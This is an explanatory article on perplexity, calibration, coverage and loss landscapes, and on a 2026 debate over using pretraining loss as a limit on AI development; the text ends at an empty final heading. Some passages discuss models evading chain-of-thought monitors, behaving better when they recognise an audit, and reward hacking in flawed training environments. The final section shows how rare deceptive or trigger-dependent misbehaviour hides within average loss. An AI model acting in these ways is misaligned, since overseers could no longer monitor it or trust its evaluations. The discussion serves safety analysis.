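# What perplexity, calibration and loss can and cannot show about the safety of language models

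## What do perplexity, calibration and the loss landscape measure?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand entries or more. To write an answer, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

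Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text of any kind. Post-training is all the training after that: fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on people's judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it.

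Researchers describe the quality of language models by measuring how well a model predicts text, whether its probabilities match how often it is right, and how its loss (its average prediction error) changes as its weights change. People concerned with safety instead want to know how a model behaves when its behaviour could contribute to harm. Such behaviour includes deceiving a user, helping someone build a weapon, and acting well under test but differently in some rare condition, but usually not writing a clumsy sentence.

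### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The probabilities below are invented values that a model might assign to the four tokens of Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate". The surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2.

| Token (with its leading space) | Probability, given the text before it | Surprise in nats | Surprise in bits | Bytes |
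|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 2.773 | 4 | 1 |
| really | 1/32 | 3.466 | 5 | 7 |
| like | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 | 5 |
| chocolate | 1/64 | 4.159 | 6 | 10 |
| Whole sentence | 1/131,072 | 11.784 | 17 | 23 |

The loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average surprise per token, which here is 11.784 ÷ 4 = 2.946 nats. A model that gave every token probability 1 would have a loss of zero, and a single token with a probability close to zero can make the loss arbitrarily large. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^2.946, or about 19. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Developers measure the loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, because a model can score well on training text by memorising it.

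*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a token's surprise in bits is the least space needed to store it for a reader who has the same model. The sentence takes 184 bits as plain text (23 bytes of 8 bits) and 17 bits with the model's help, or 17 ÷ 23 = 0.74 bits per byte. Greene ran the open model Qwen3-14B over a megabyte of 2026 news published after the model's release and got 0.60 bits per byte, while the ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03. The same model needed 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*, so loss depends on both the model and the text.

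Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Suppose another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc", with probability 1/32, and "olate", with probability 1/2. The sentence is as probable as before, so prediction has not improved, but the same 11.784 nats are now averaged over five tokens. The loss therefore drops to 2.357 and the perplexity to 10.6.

This matters in practice because OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity as a basis for common limits on AI development. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that OpenAI's rival Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which makes its models' perplexity per token look lower. A change of tokenizer can also distort one company's results over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As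 Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for the new tokenizer the company adopted with GPT-4o.

Bits per byte removes this particular distortion, because the number of bytes belongs to the text. The conversion, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) sets out, is

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss in nats ÷ ln 2

and both tokenizers in the example come out at 0.74. It isn't neutral in every respect, though. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that give all V tokens of their vocabulary the same probability. Such a model scores (tokens per byte) × log₂ V. A bigger vocabulary means fewer tokens but more bits for each, and the two effects don't cancel: on English web text the score was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000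 differed by 0.88 bits per byte before either model had learned anything. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can do all that one would want, which is to score only the true probabilities best, give identical predictions identical scores, and rate all untrained models equally. Bits per byte fails only the last of these, so it remains a reasonable choice for comparing predictions, if not for crediting the difference to what a model learned.

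### Why a loss does not show how far a model is from perfect

Some of the surprise lies in the text. Many words can follow "I really like", and no predictor, however good, could always know which one the writer chose. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. The expected loss then splits in two, an identity that Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, build on:

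−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which is the lowest loss any model can achieve. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

The loss alone does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is KL divergence. If two tokens are always equally likely to come next in a text, and a model gives them probabilities of 93.3% and 6.7%, its loss is 1.386 nats, half of it entropy and half KL divergence. If four tokens are always equally likely and a model gives each of them exactly 25%, its loss is also 1.386 nats, but all of it is entropy, because the model's predictions match the true probabilities.

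Nobody knows the entropy of real language. A model's average surprise gives an upper bound on it, and that bound keeps changing. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter, and thought that the figure levelled off once they had seen about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports a repeat of this experiment with four open models. On web text, the surprise per character was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context and showed no sign of levelling off, although it did seem to level off on poetry. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) describes accurate estimates from the usual kind of language model as computationally infeasible at present. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various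 Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.71 bits per byte for a collection of 10,000 texts, which is also an upper bound.

Comparing two models' losses on the same text shows which model is closer to the true distribution, but not how close either one is. The entropy is the same for both models, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences from the true distribution. KL divergence can also compare two models directly, with one of them standing in for the true distribution. Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of around 0.1 bits per byte between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The median was 0.40 between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, and 2.2 between models picked at random from different families.

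There is a further gap between the loss and behaviour. During the measurement the model always receives the real preceding words. After "I really" comes "like", whatever the model would have written there. In use it receives its own earlier output, and a small oddity can lead it into text unlike anything in the held-out data. Ahmed and Singh quote a bound on how far the two situations can drift apart. If the KL divergence is below ε per token over a text of T tokens, then the model's total surprise at human text and its total surprise at its own text differ by at most

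√(2ε(T+1)) × (T ln M + ln(1/ε))

where M is the size of the vocabulary. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and an ε of 1/1,000, which would be a very accurate model, this comes to more than 1,000 × ln M, the largest entropy that any distribution over such answers can have. The bound therefore excludes nothing. That is a worst case and doesn't prove that accurate models go astray; it means that accuracy on other people's text carries no guarantee of this kind. And deception or harmful compliance happens in the text that the model writes.

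The loss that companies publish usually describes the base model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two products with the same base model and opposite safety training would therefore have the same pretraining loss.

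### Calibration

The loss depends on both how often a model is right and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and a model can be better on one and worse on the other. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this for yes-or-no questions and a model whose confidence never varies. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and always assigns 99.9% probability to its answer. Its loss is 0.69, nearly all of it from the mistakes. A model that is right only 80% of the time and assigns 80% probability to each answer has a loss of 0.50, so anyone choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model.

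A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other level of confidence. A less accurate model can still be calibrated. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence in each answer is the probability it assigns to the token A, B, C or D. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the same answer can be written in different tokens, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. Calibration depends on the set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on medicine.

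The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. Here are twenty invented answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.050 |
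| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| All | 20 | 13 | 65% | | ECE = 0.075 |

Overconfidence in high-confidence predictions and underconfidence in low-confidence ones both add to the calibration error. In practice, a group often covers a range of confidence levels, such as 80% to 100%, so overconfidence and underconfidence within the group can cancel out and be missing from the measured error.

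A forecaster who says "65% likely to be correct" for each of the same twenty answers has an ECE of zero, because all the answers fall into one group and 65% of them are correct. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The model in the table has a worse ECE but separates a group that is 80% right from one that is 40% right. It also has a lower loss, 0.615 against 0.647 for the constant forecast, when the same formula is applied to the probability each gave to the actual outcome, whether the answer was right or wrong. Base models are often calibrated, because training on the loss tends to remove mismatches that are easy to correct, but a low ECE does not mean that a model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

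### The loss as a function of the weights

A finished model has fixed weights, so it has one loss on a given text. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. If a model had only two weights, we could draw this landscape as terrain whose height is the loss. Training starts at a random point and takes many small steps downhill. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower, and its basin is the surrounding region from which the downhill path ends there.

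Curvature, or sharpness, is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. For a small move in one direction, the loss rises by roughly ½hd², where d is the distance moved and h is the curvature. If h = 100, a move of 0.1 adds 0.5 nats to the loss, while if h = 1 it adds only 0.005. A real model has billions of directions, each with its own curvature, and the loss is flat in many of them. Some changes to the weights also leave every output the same, such as swapping two internal units along with all their connections.

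Kishino and colleagues observed something similar during the training of Pythia, a family of open models. Late in training, the squared distance of the weights from an earlier point grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so ten times as many steps made it about ten times as large. Over the same steps, the corresponding distance between the models' output probabilities grew only by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the model's size. Distance between weights is thus a poor guide to difference in behaviour, at least on the ordinary text they used. The loss landscape also depends on the data, so weights at the bottom of a basin for polite conversation may lie on a steep slope for some other text.

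Loss and calibration are black-box measures, which require only a model's inputs and outputs. Curvature also requires the weights, but it still describes only how good the outputs remain when the weights change. Structural analysis is any method that studies how a model computes its outputs. For example, a researcher might switch off one component and record which answers change, or use the logit lens to read a provisional next-token prediction from each layer. Structural analysis is useful because different computations can produce the same outputs. One network might add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, while another might have memorised all the sums. Their losses on two-digit numbers could be identical, and a researcher could tell them apart only by examining their internals or testing them on three-digit numbers.

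## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model, and could it mark a safety limit?

In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published their companies' pretraining losses, which AI companies usually keep secret. Pachocki, at OpenAI, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan, at Anthropic, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. They disagree about how closely lower loss corresponds to greater capability and whether limiting it would make AI development safer.

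### OpenAI's case for loss

Pachocki's argument starts from compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it in little space, and to predict well it has to learn the regularities behind the text. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, has illustrated this with a detective novel, where a reader who can fill in the murderer's name on the last page must have followed the plot. On Pachocki's view, training a compressor on a very large amount of data produces the intelligence, and the techniques developers apply afterwards mostly make use of it. The base model's loss should then be the most direct record of progress.

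OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each level of loss, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives more exact values for the two newest models. Raschka points out that the chart uses natural logarithms, so the perplexities can be calculated directly from the published losses.

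| Model or level | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Effective step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Later models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | New abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | At about 0.76, solving one open mathematical problem after another |
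| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

The perplexities look close together, but they are averages per token. A 1,000-token file that takes 164 bytes to store using GPT-4's predictions takes 137 bytes using those of a model with a loss of 0.76. The second model also gives the whole file a probability about 10^65 times higher.

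Loss has several advantages as a basis for safety limits. It covers a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate as a benchmark does once models answer nearly everything correctly. It could warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and a developer can measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power doesn't account for. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 training operations as the threshold for their strictest duties, but Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan agrees that loss is now a far better guide to capability than the total computing power used in training.

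Pachocki proposes a series of "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misconduct. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get worse as loss falls, and expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested.

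A milestone of this kind may be reached soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about eleven weeks at the newer rate and almost a year and a half at the older one. According to 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, Pachocki attributes most of this year's speed-up to long-running research and more computing power, and only a small part to AI doing the research. But Pachocki also thinks AI could start making fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

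### Doubts about the published curve

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these measurements, because the test text is private. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the test set is also small. This is less of a problem for ranking models than for stating any one model's loss, because all the models are tested on the same text and a stretch of unusually hard code raises every model's loss together. It is more of a problem for drawing conclusions about other kinds of text. Tokenizers are a further complication, although Davidmanheim reports that several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for them isn't hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

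The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Newer models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on everything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. It measured the loss of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all from after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that code alone explains the curve's shape, though the developers of open models may balance their training data differently from OpenAI.

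Anthropic's loss curve provides another, limited check. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 over 23 months, from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell by another 0.054 over the next 21 months, to 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. The decline sped up, but by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of seven in OpenAI's data. Part of OpenAI's acceleration may therefore be specific to OpenAI. Mowshowitz observes that the company's loss had hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which left plenty of room for rapid improvement later.

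Pachocki concedes another weakness, which is that the entropy of the test code, the lowest possible loss on it, is unknown. If it is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of its avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only about an eighth. Equal drops in loss needn't mean equal changes in anything that matters, and the curve doesn't show in advance which abilities a given loss will bring. Pachocki does not know what the 0.68 to 0.70 window will bring, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

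### Reinforcement learning can raise capability without lowering the loss

Kaplan first objects that a limit on loss would miss what reinforcement learning adds. To show this, Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, which the page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. This method gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, on the same scale, and fits these values to all the results together. A model therefore gets a score even if it was run on only some of the benchmarks.

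| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. They score 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A loss limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Anthropic's three Sonnet models show the same pattern, gaining 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models as publicly available, so comparisons between the two companies are shaky. The argument relies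 on comparisons within each company, which this difference doesn't affect.

Loss and measured capability have also sped up at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index started rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in that period. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but the index did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis about the 2026 mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Benchmarks often let a model write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and two models with similar losses can gain very different amounts from doing so. METR published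 the idea in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

Loss is still informative. 机器之心 gives the loss and the score for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. The loss goes from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score from 169.9 to 186.3, with a correlation of −0.95. Both improved with time, which would produce some correlation even if neither influenced the other, and one pair is out of order, since an internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points worse. Still, ranking the seven models by loss alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by score. Loss fails to track capability when companies change how much reinforcement learning they do, and a cap on loss would give them a strong reason to change it.

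### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov tried to put a number on this, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. The analysis fits a simple equation,

ECI score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

after converting the losses so that they don't depend on the tokenizer. The coefficient c says how much the score rises per year among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the equation as a whole accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The best open-weight reasoning models were meanwhile improving by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

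If the same held at the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Gains that now take one year would take about 1.9 years, or between 1.3 and 2.9 given the interval. Ivanov points out that halving the speed might still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowing. But a developer exactly at the limit would still go on producing more capable models.

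Nineteen models is a small sample for a regression, particularly when loss and release date are related. Most of Ivanov's variations on the method changed the result little. Restricting the data to one developer could change it more, but 52% stayed within the error bars. The harder problem is that these models come from a period without a cap. If companies had been unable to improve their base models, they would have put more money and people into post-training, and progress at a fixed loss might have been faster than 6.9 points a year. It might also have been slower, if post-training can improve a given base model only up to a limit.

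Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a cap on the models companies train would not stop their research, so they would keep developing better algorithms and could leap ahead once the cap ended. Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power.

### Coverage

How much post-training can draw out of a base model depends on which answers the model can produce. Reinforcement learning trains on a sample of the model's own answers, so if the sample contains no correct answer, there is nothing to reinforce. The important quantity is therefore the probability the base model gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this quantity "coverage" and develop a theory of it in *The Coverage Principle*.

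The definition compares the model with a source of good answers, such as an expert. If the expert gives an answer with probability p and the model gives it with probability q, the model misses that answer at level N when q is no more than p/N. N is roughly the number of attempts available, and the model should miss as small a share of the expert's answers as possible.

A model can have a lower loss than another without being more capable, as an example with two hypothetical base models illustrates. Both models answer the same questions, each of which has one right answer. Of these questions, 90% are easy and 10% are hard.

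| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, easy questions | 99% | 20% |
| Probability of the right answer, hard questions | 0.0001% | 5% |
| Average surprise at the right answer, in nats | 1.39 | 1.75 |
| Questions right in a single attempt | 89.1% | 18.5% |
| Questions with at least one right answer in 100 attempts | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| Share of answers missed at N = 100 | 10% | 0% |

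Model A has the lower loss and does far better on a single attempt. But it almost never answers a hard question correctly, so reinforcement learning with 100 samples per question would have almost no right answers to reinforce on those questions. Model B produces a right answer to almost every question given enough attempts. If a program can check the answers, training can make the right ones common, and B could become the more capable model despite its higher loss.

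A low loss does guarantee some coverage. Write K for the KL divergence between the expert's and the model's probabilities over whole answers. Then

share of answers missed at N ≤ K ÷ (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

for any N above 1. To see why, let r = p/q for each answer. The quantity ln r − 1 + 1/r is never negative, it grows with r once r exceeds 1, and its average over the expert's answers is at most K. So the share of answers where r reaches N cannot be larger than K divided by the value of that quantity at N. In the example the expert always gives the one right answer, which makes the entropy zero and K equal to the loss. For model A the formula allows up to 38% missed answers at N = 100, and the real figure is 10%.

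The guarantee gets much weaker for long answers, because K adds up over the tokens. A model whose KL divergence is only 0.01 nats per token reaches K = 10 over an answer of 1,000 tokens, and the formula then rules out nothing until N exceeds about 60,000. Actual coverage can be far better. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can become good on new data sooner than the loss does, without the same dependence on length. They also show that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods such as best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the best. They therefore consider coverage a better predictor than loss of what a base model can become.

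Coverage would also reconcile much of what Pachocki and Kaplan say. If GPT-4o's base model already gave useful lines of reasoning a small but workable probability, reinforcement learning could turn them into o1's performance with no change in pretraining loss. And if GPT-3.5's base model gave them almost none, the fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 mattered for the later reasoning models, as Pachocki believes. Neither company has published the coverage figures needed to test this.

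Coverage is harder than loss to use as the basis for a safety limit, because someone has to choose the questions and be able to recognise a good answer, whereas loss needs only text. Loss therefore still has appeal for abilities that nobody has thought of yet.

### What companies would do under a limit

A measure that is useful for forecasting can stop being useful once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Kaplan argues that loss is especially vulnerable to this because customers don't pay for it. A company that wanted a worse score on the capabilities index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, but it could make its model's loss worse at almost no cost.

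A developer could easily raise a model's loss without making it less capable. If the loss is 0.68 nats, for example, the developer could reserve 10% of the probability at every step for a dummy token that never occurs in real text. All other probabilities shrink by a tenth, and the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, to 0.785, which is above GPT-6.2 Astra's. When the model is used, the developer blocks the dummy token and rescales the remaining probabilities, which restores the original model. In a simpler example from Ivanov, a model that can never write the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

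An auditor with access to the model would spot the dummy token immediately. Kaplan's examples are harder to police, since each could have an innocent reason. Developers normally reduce the training step size towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do this. They could add other training objectives alongside next-token prediction, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which does not train on this loss. They could also format the test text slightly differently from the training text. None of these choices would necessarily weaken the final model after reinforcement learning. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer determined to sabotage its own score could do so easily. In practice, a limit on loss would need inspectors who know how the company trained the model.

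Kaplan also worries that companies that comply, if they cannot improve pretraining, will apply more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models, perhaps even slipping next-token prediction into that later stage. Kaplan considers this route more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and a scoring flaw in one can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task. Anthropic has linked some of its recent incidents to flawed environments.

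To support this, Kaplan published misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four models that went through the same round of post-training. The scores improved with the size and strength of the base model: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The evidence is thin, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in an evaluation, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. The scores also don't test the central claim, which would require comparing a small base model given heavy reinforcement learning with an equally capable large one given less.

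The evidence on monitoring favours Pachocki. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a review of published results, finds that base models with lower perplexity reliably lead to finished models that can do more work without writing out their reasoning. This leaves less evidence for monitors that read the reasoning. Kaplan accepts much of this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. A better monitor of written reasoning is of little help when the reasoning isn't written down. The reply that monitors are models too, and will improve along with the models they watch, may hold for monitors that look at actions.

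This is a narrower and more defensible reason to limit loss than the general argument about intelligence. If falling loss erodes the main tool for monitoring models, it makes sense to pause at some level of loss until there is a replacement, which is the milestone Pachocki suggests. Such a cap would still need accompanying limits on reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds other measurements: the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would test internal models before release, which both companies have committed to. A company might also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. This approach is more complete than a single number, but that also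 makes it harder to write into a rule that competitors will trust.

### Capability and conduct

Most of the measurements in this dispute are of what models can do. Even a test of whether a model can evade a monitor measures an ability, which the model may never use. Safety also depends on what a model does with its abilities when it has a choice.

Pretraining loss is a partial guide to ability because predicting text requires knowledge and skill. It was not meant as a guide to conduct, since the text a base model learns to predict includes honest and fraudulent reports, safety manuals and threats, and the model lowers its loss by predicting all of them well. A model that can convincingly continue a swindler's letter has learned something about how swindlers write, but whether it will swindle anyone depends largely on post-training. Coverage matters there too, because a base model that gives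 some probability to a good answer usually gives some to a harmful one, and training can make either common.

The evidence on how loss relates to conduct is mixed. Kaplan's four models behaved better as their base models got stronger, but draganover's review finds that stronger base models are harder to monitor. Measuring the loss of the finished model instead of the base model would not resolve this, because loss is an average and sufficiently rare conduct barely changes it.

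## How much bad behaviour can fit inside a good average loss?

Suppose one model always behaves well, and a second model is identical except that it gives a harmful response one time in a hundred. If responses are 1,000 tokens long, the second model's loss on ordinary text can be at most 0.00001 nats per token higher. A short proof shows that this limit holds for any model and any kind of harm.

### Harm in a small share of responses

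Let g(y) be the probability that the well-behaved model gives to a whole response y. The second model behaves like the first with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks a response from some harmful distribution h. Its probability for any response is then

q(y) = (1 − ε) × g(y) + ε × h(y)

The last term is never negative, so q(y) is at least (1 − ε) × g(y). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

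−ln q(y) ≤ −ln g(y) − ln(1 − ε)

The surprise at the whole response therefore rises by at most −ln(1 − ε), however long the response is and whatever h contains. For ε = 1% this is 0.01005 nats, and dividing by 1,000 tokens gives the 0.00001 nats per token.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) applies this argument to image-generating models. The paper describes a mixture that produces white noise 99% of the time, which raises its loss by at most 4.61 nats per image. Even for images of only 32 by 32 pixels, the losses of two ordinary models can differ by thousands of nats.

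The table applies the formula to responses of 1,000 tokens. For scale, the last column shows how long OpenAI's loss took to fall by the same amount at its average rate since February 2026. Cotra and Denain estimate that rate at 0.156 nats a year.

| Share of harmful responses | Largest rise per response, in nats | Largest rise per token, in nats | Equivalent progress at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
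| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.000001 | 3 minutes |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.00001 | 34 minutes |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 6 hours |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0007 | 1.6 days |
| 99% | 4.605 | 0.0046 | 11 days |

Loss fell by about 0.23 nats from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, some 23,000 times the rise for a model that misbehaves in 1% of its responses. That rise is about 0.00001 nats, a hundredth of the smallest difference visible in the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published to three decimal places.

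An auditor who had both models could easily detect the difference by running them on the same text. In practice, the auditor has only one model, with no well-behaved version to compare it with, and many harmless changes to the training could have moved its loss by more than 0.00001.

A real model writes one token at a time, but it can still behave like this mixture. It might go wrong from the first token in 1% of responses. The extra loss on ordinary text then falls mostly on the first few tokens, where good and harmful responses diverge. Or it might have about a 0.001% chance of going wrong at every token, which adds up to 1% over 1,000 tokens. Either way, an ordinary response keeps 99% of its former probability, so the total increase in loss is the same.

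Theis and colleagues add a qualification that matters for chat models. Their mixture mostly generates noise when it starts from nothing. When it fills in the missing part of a real image, though, it mostly uses the good component, because the visible part is strong evidence against noise. Something similar would happen with a language model that mixed 1% good text with 99% gibberish. If the good component's loss on a 20-token prompt is 1 nat per token lower than the gibberish component's, the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the good component by e^20, and the share of gibberish in the responses falls from 99% to about 0.00002%.

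This protection fails if the harmful component predicts prompts as well as the good one, because the prompt is then no evidence against it. An example is a model that always interprets prompts correctly but sometimes gives deceptive answers. The mixture argument therefore applies better to competent misbehaviour than to a breakdown into nonsense.

The bound shows that such a model could exist, not that training tends to produce one. But training on ordinary text creates very little pressure to remove such a fault, because removing it completely would lower the loss by at most 0.00001 nats per token.

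### Harm on rare inputs

A model may also misbehave only on certain inputs, for example when a prompt mentions a particular company. If inputs have similar lengths, the average loss then changes by

share of inputs affected × change in loss on those inputs

Suppose a fault adds 1 nat per token to the loss on one input in ten million. An increase of that size would more than double the loss of OpenAI's best model, but the average over all inputs rises by only 0.0000001 nats per token. A service with a billion uses a day would receive about 100 such inputs a day.

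The measured loss would probably not change. A test set of 100,000 documents has only a 1% chance of containing even one of these inputs. Adding more ordinary text helps little, because a set of 100 million documents would contain about ten such inputs, but their effect on the average would still be 0.0000001. Estimating how often rare failures happen requires searching for the failures themselves.

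The average loss also doesn't measure how serious an error is. A wrong digit in a medicine's dose may be a single token, and it may add no more to the loss than an unusual synonym. Even if a fault were common enough to raise the loss noticeably, the loss alone would not distinguish it from a slight weakness in style.

### What a small divergence guarantees

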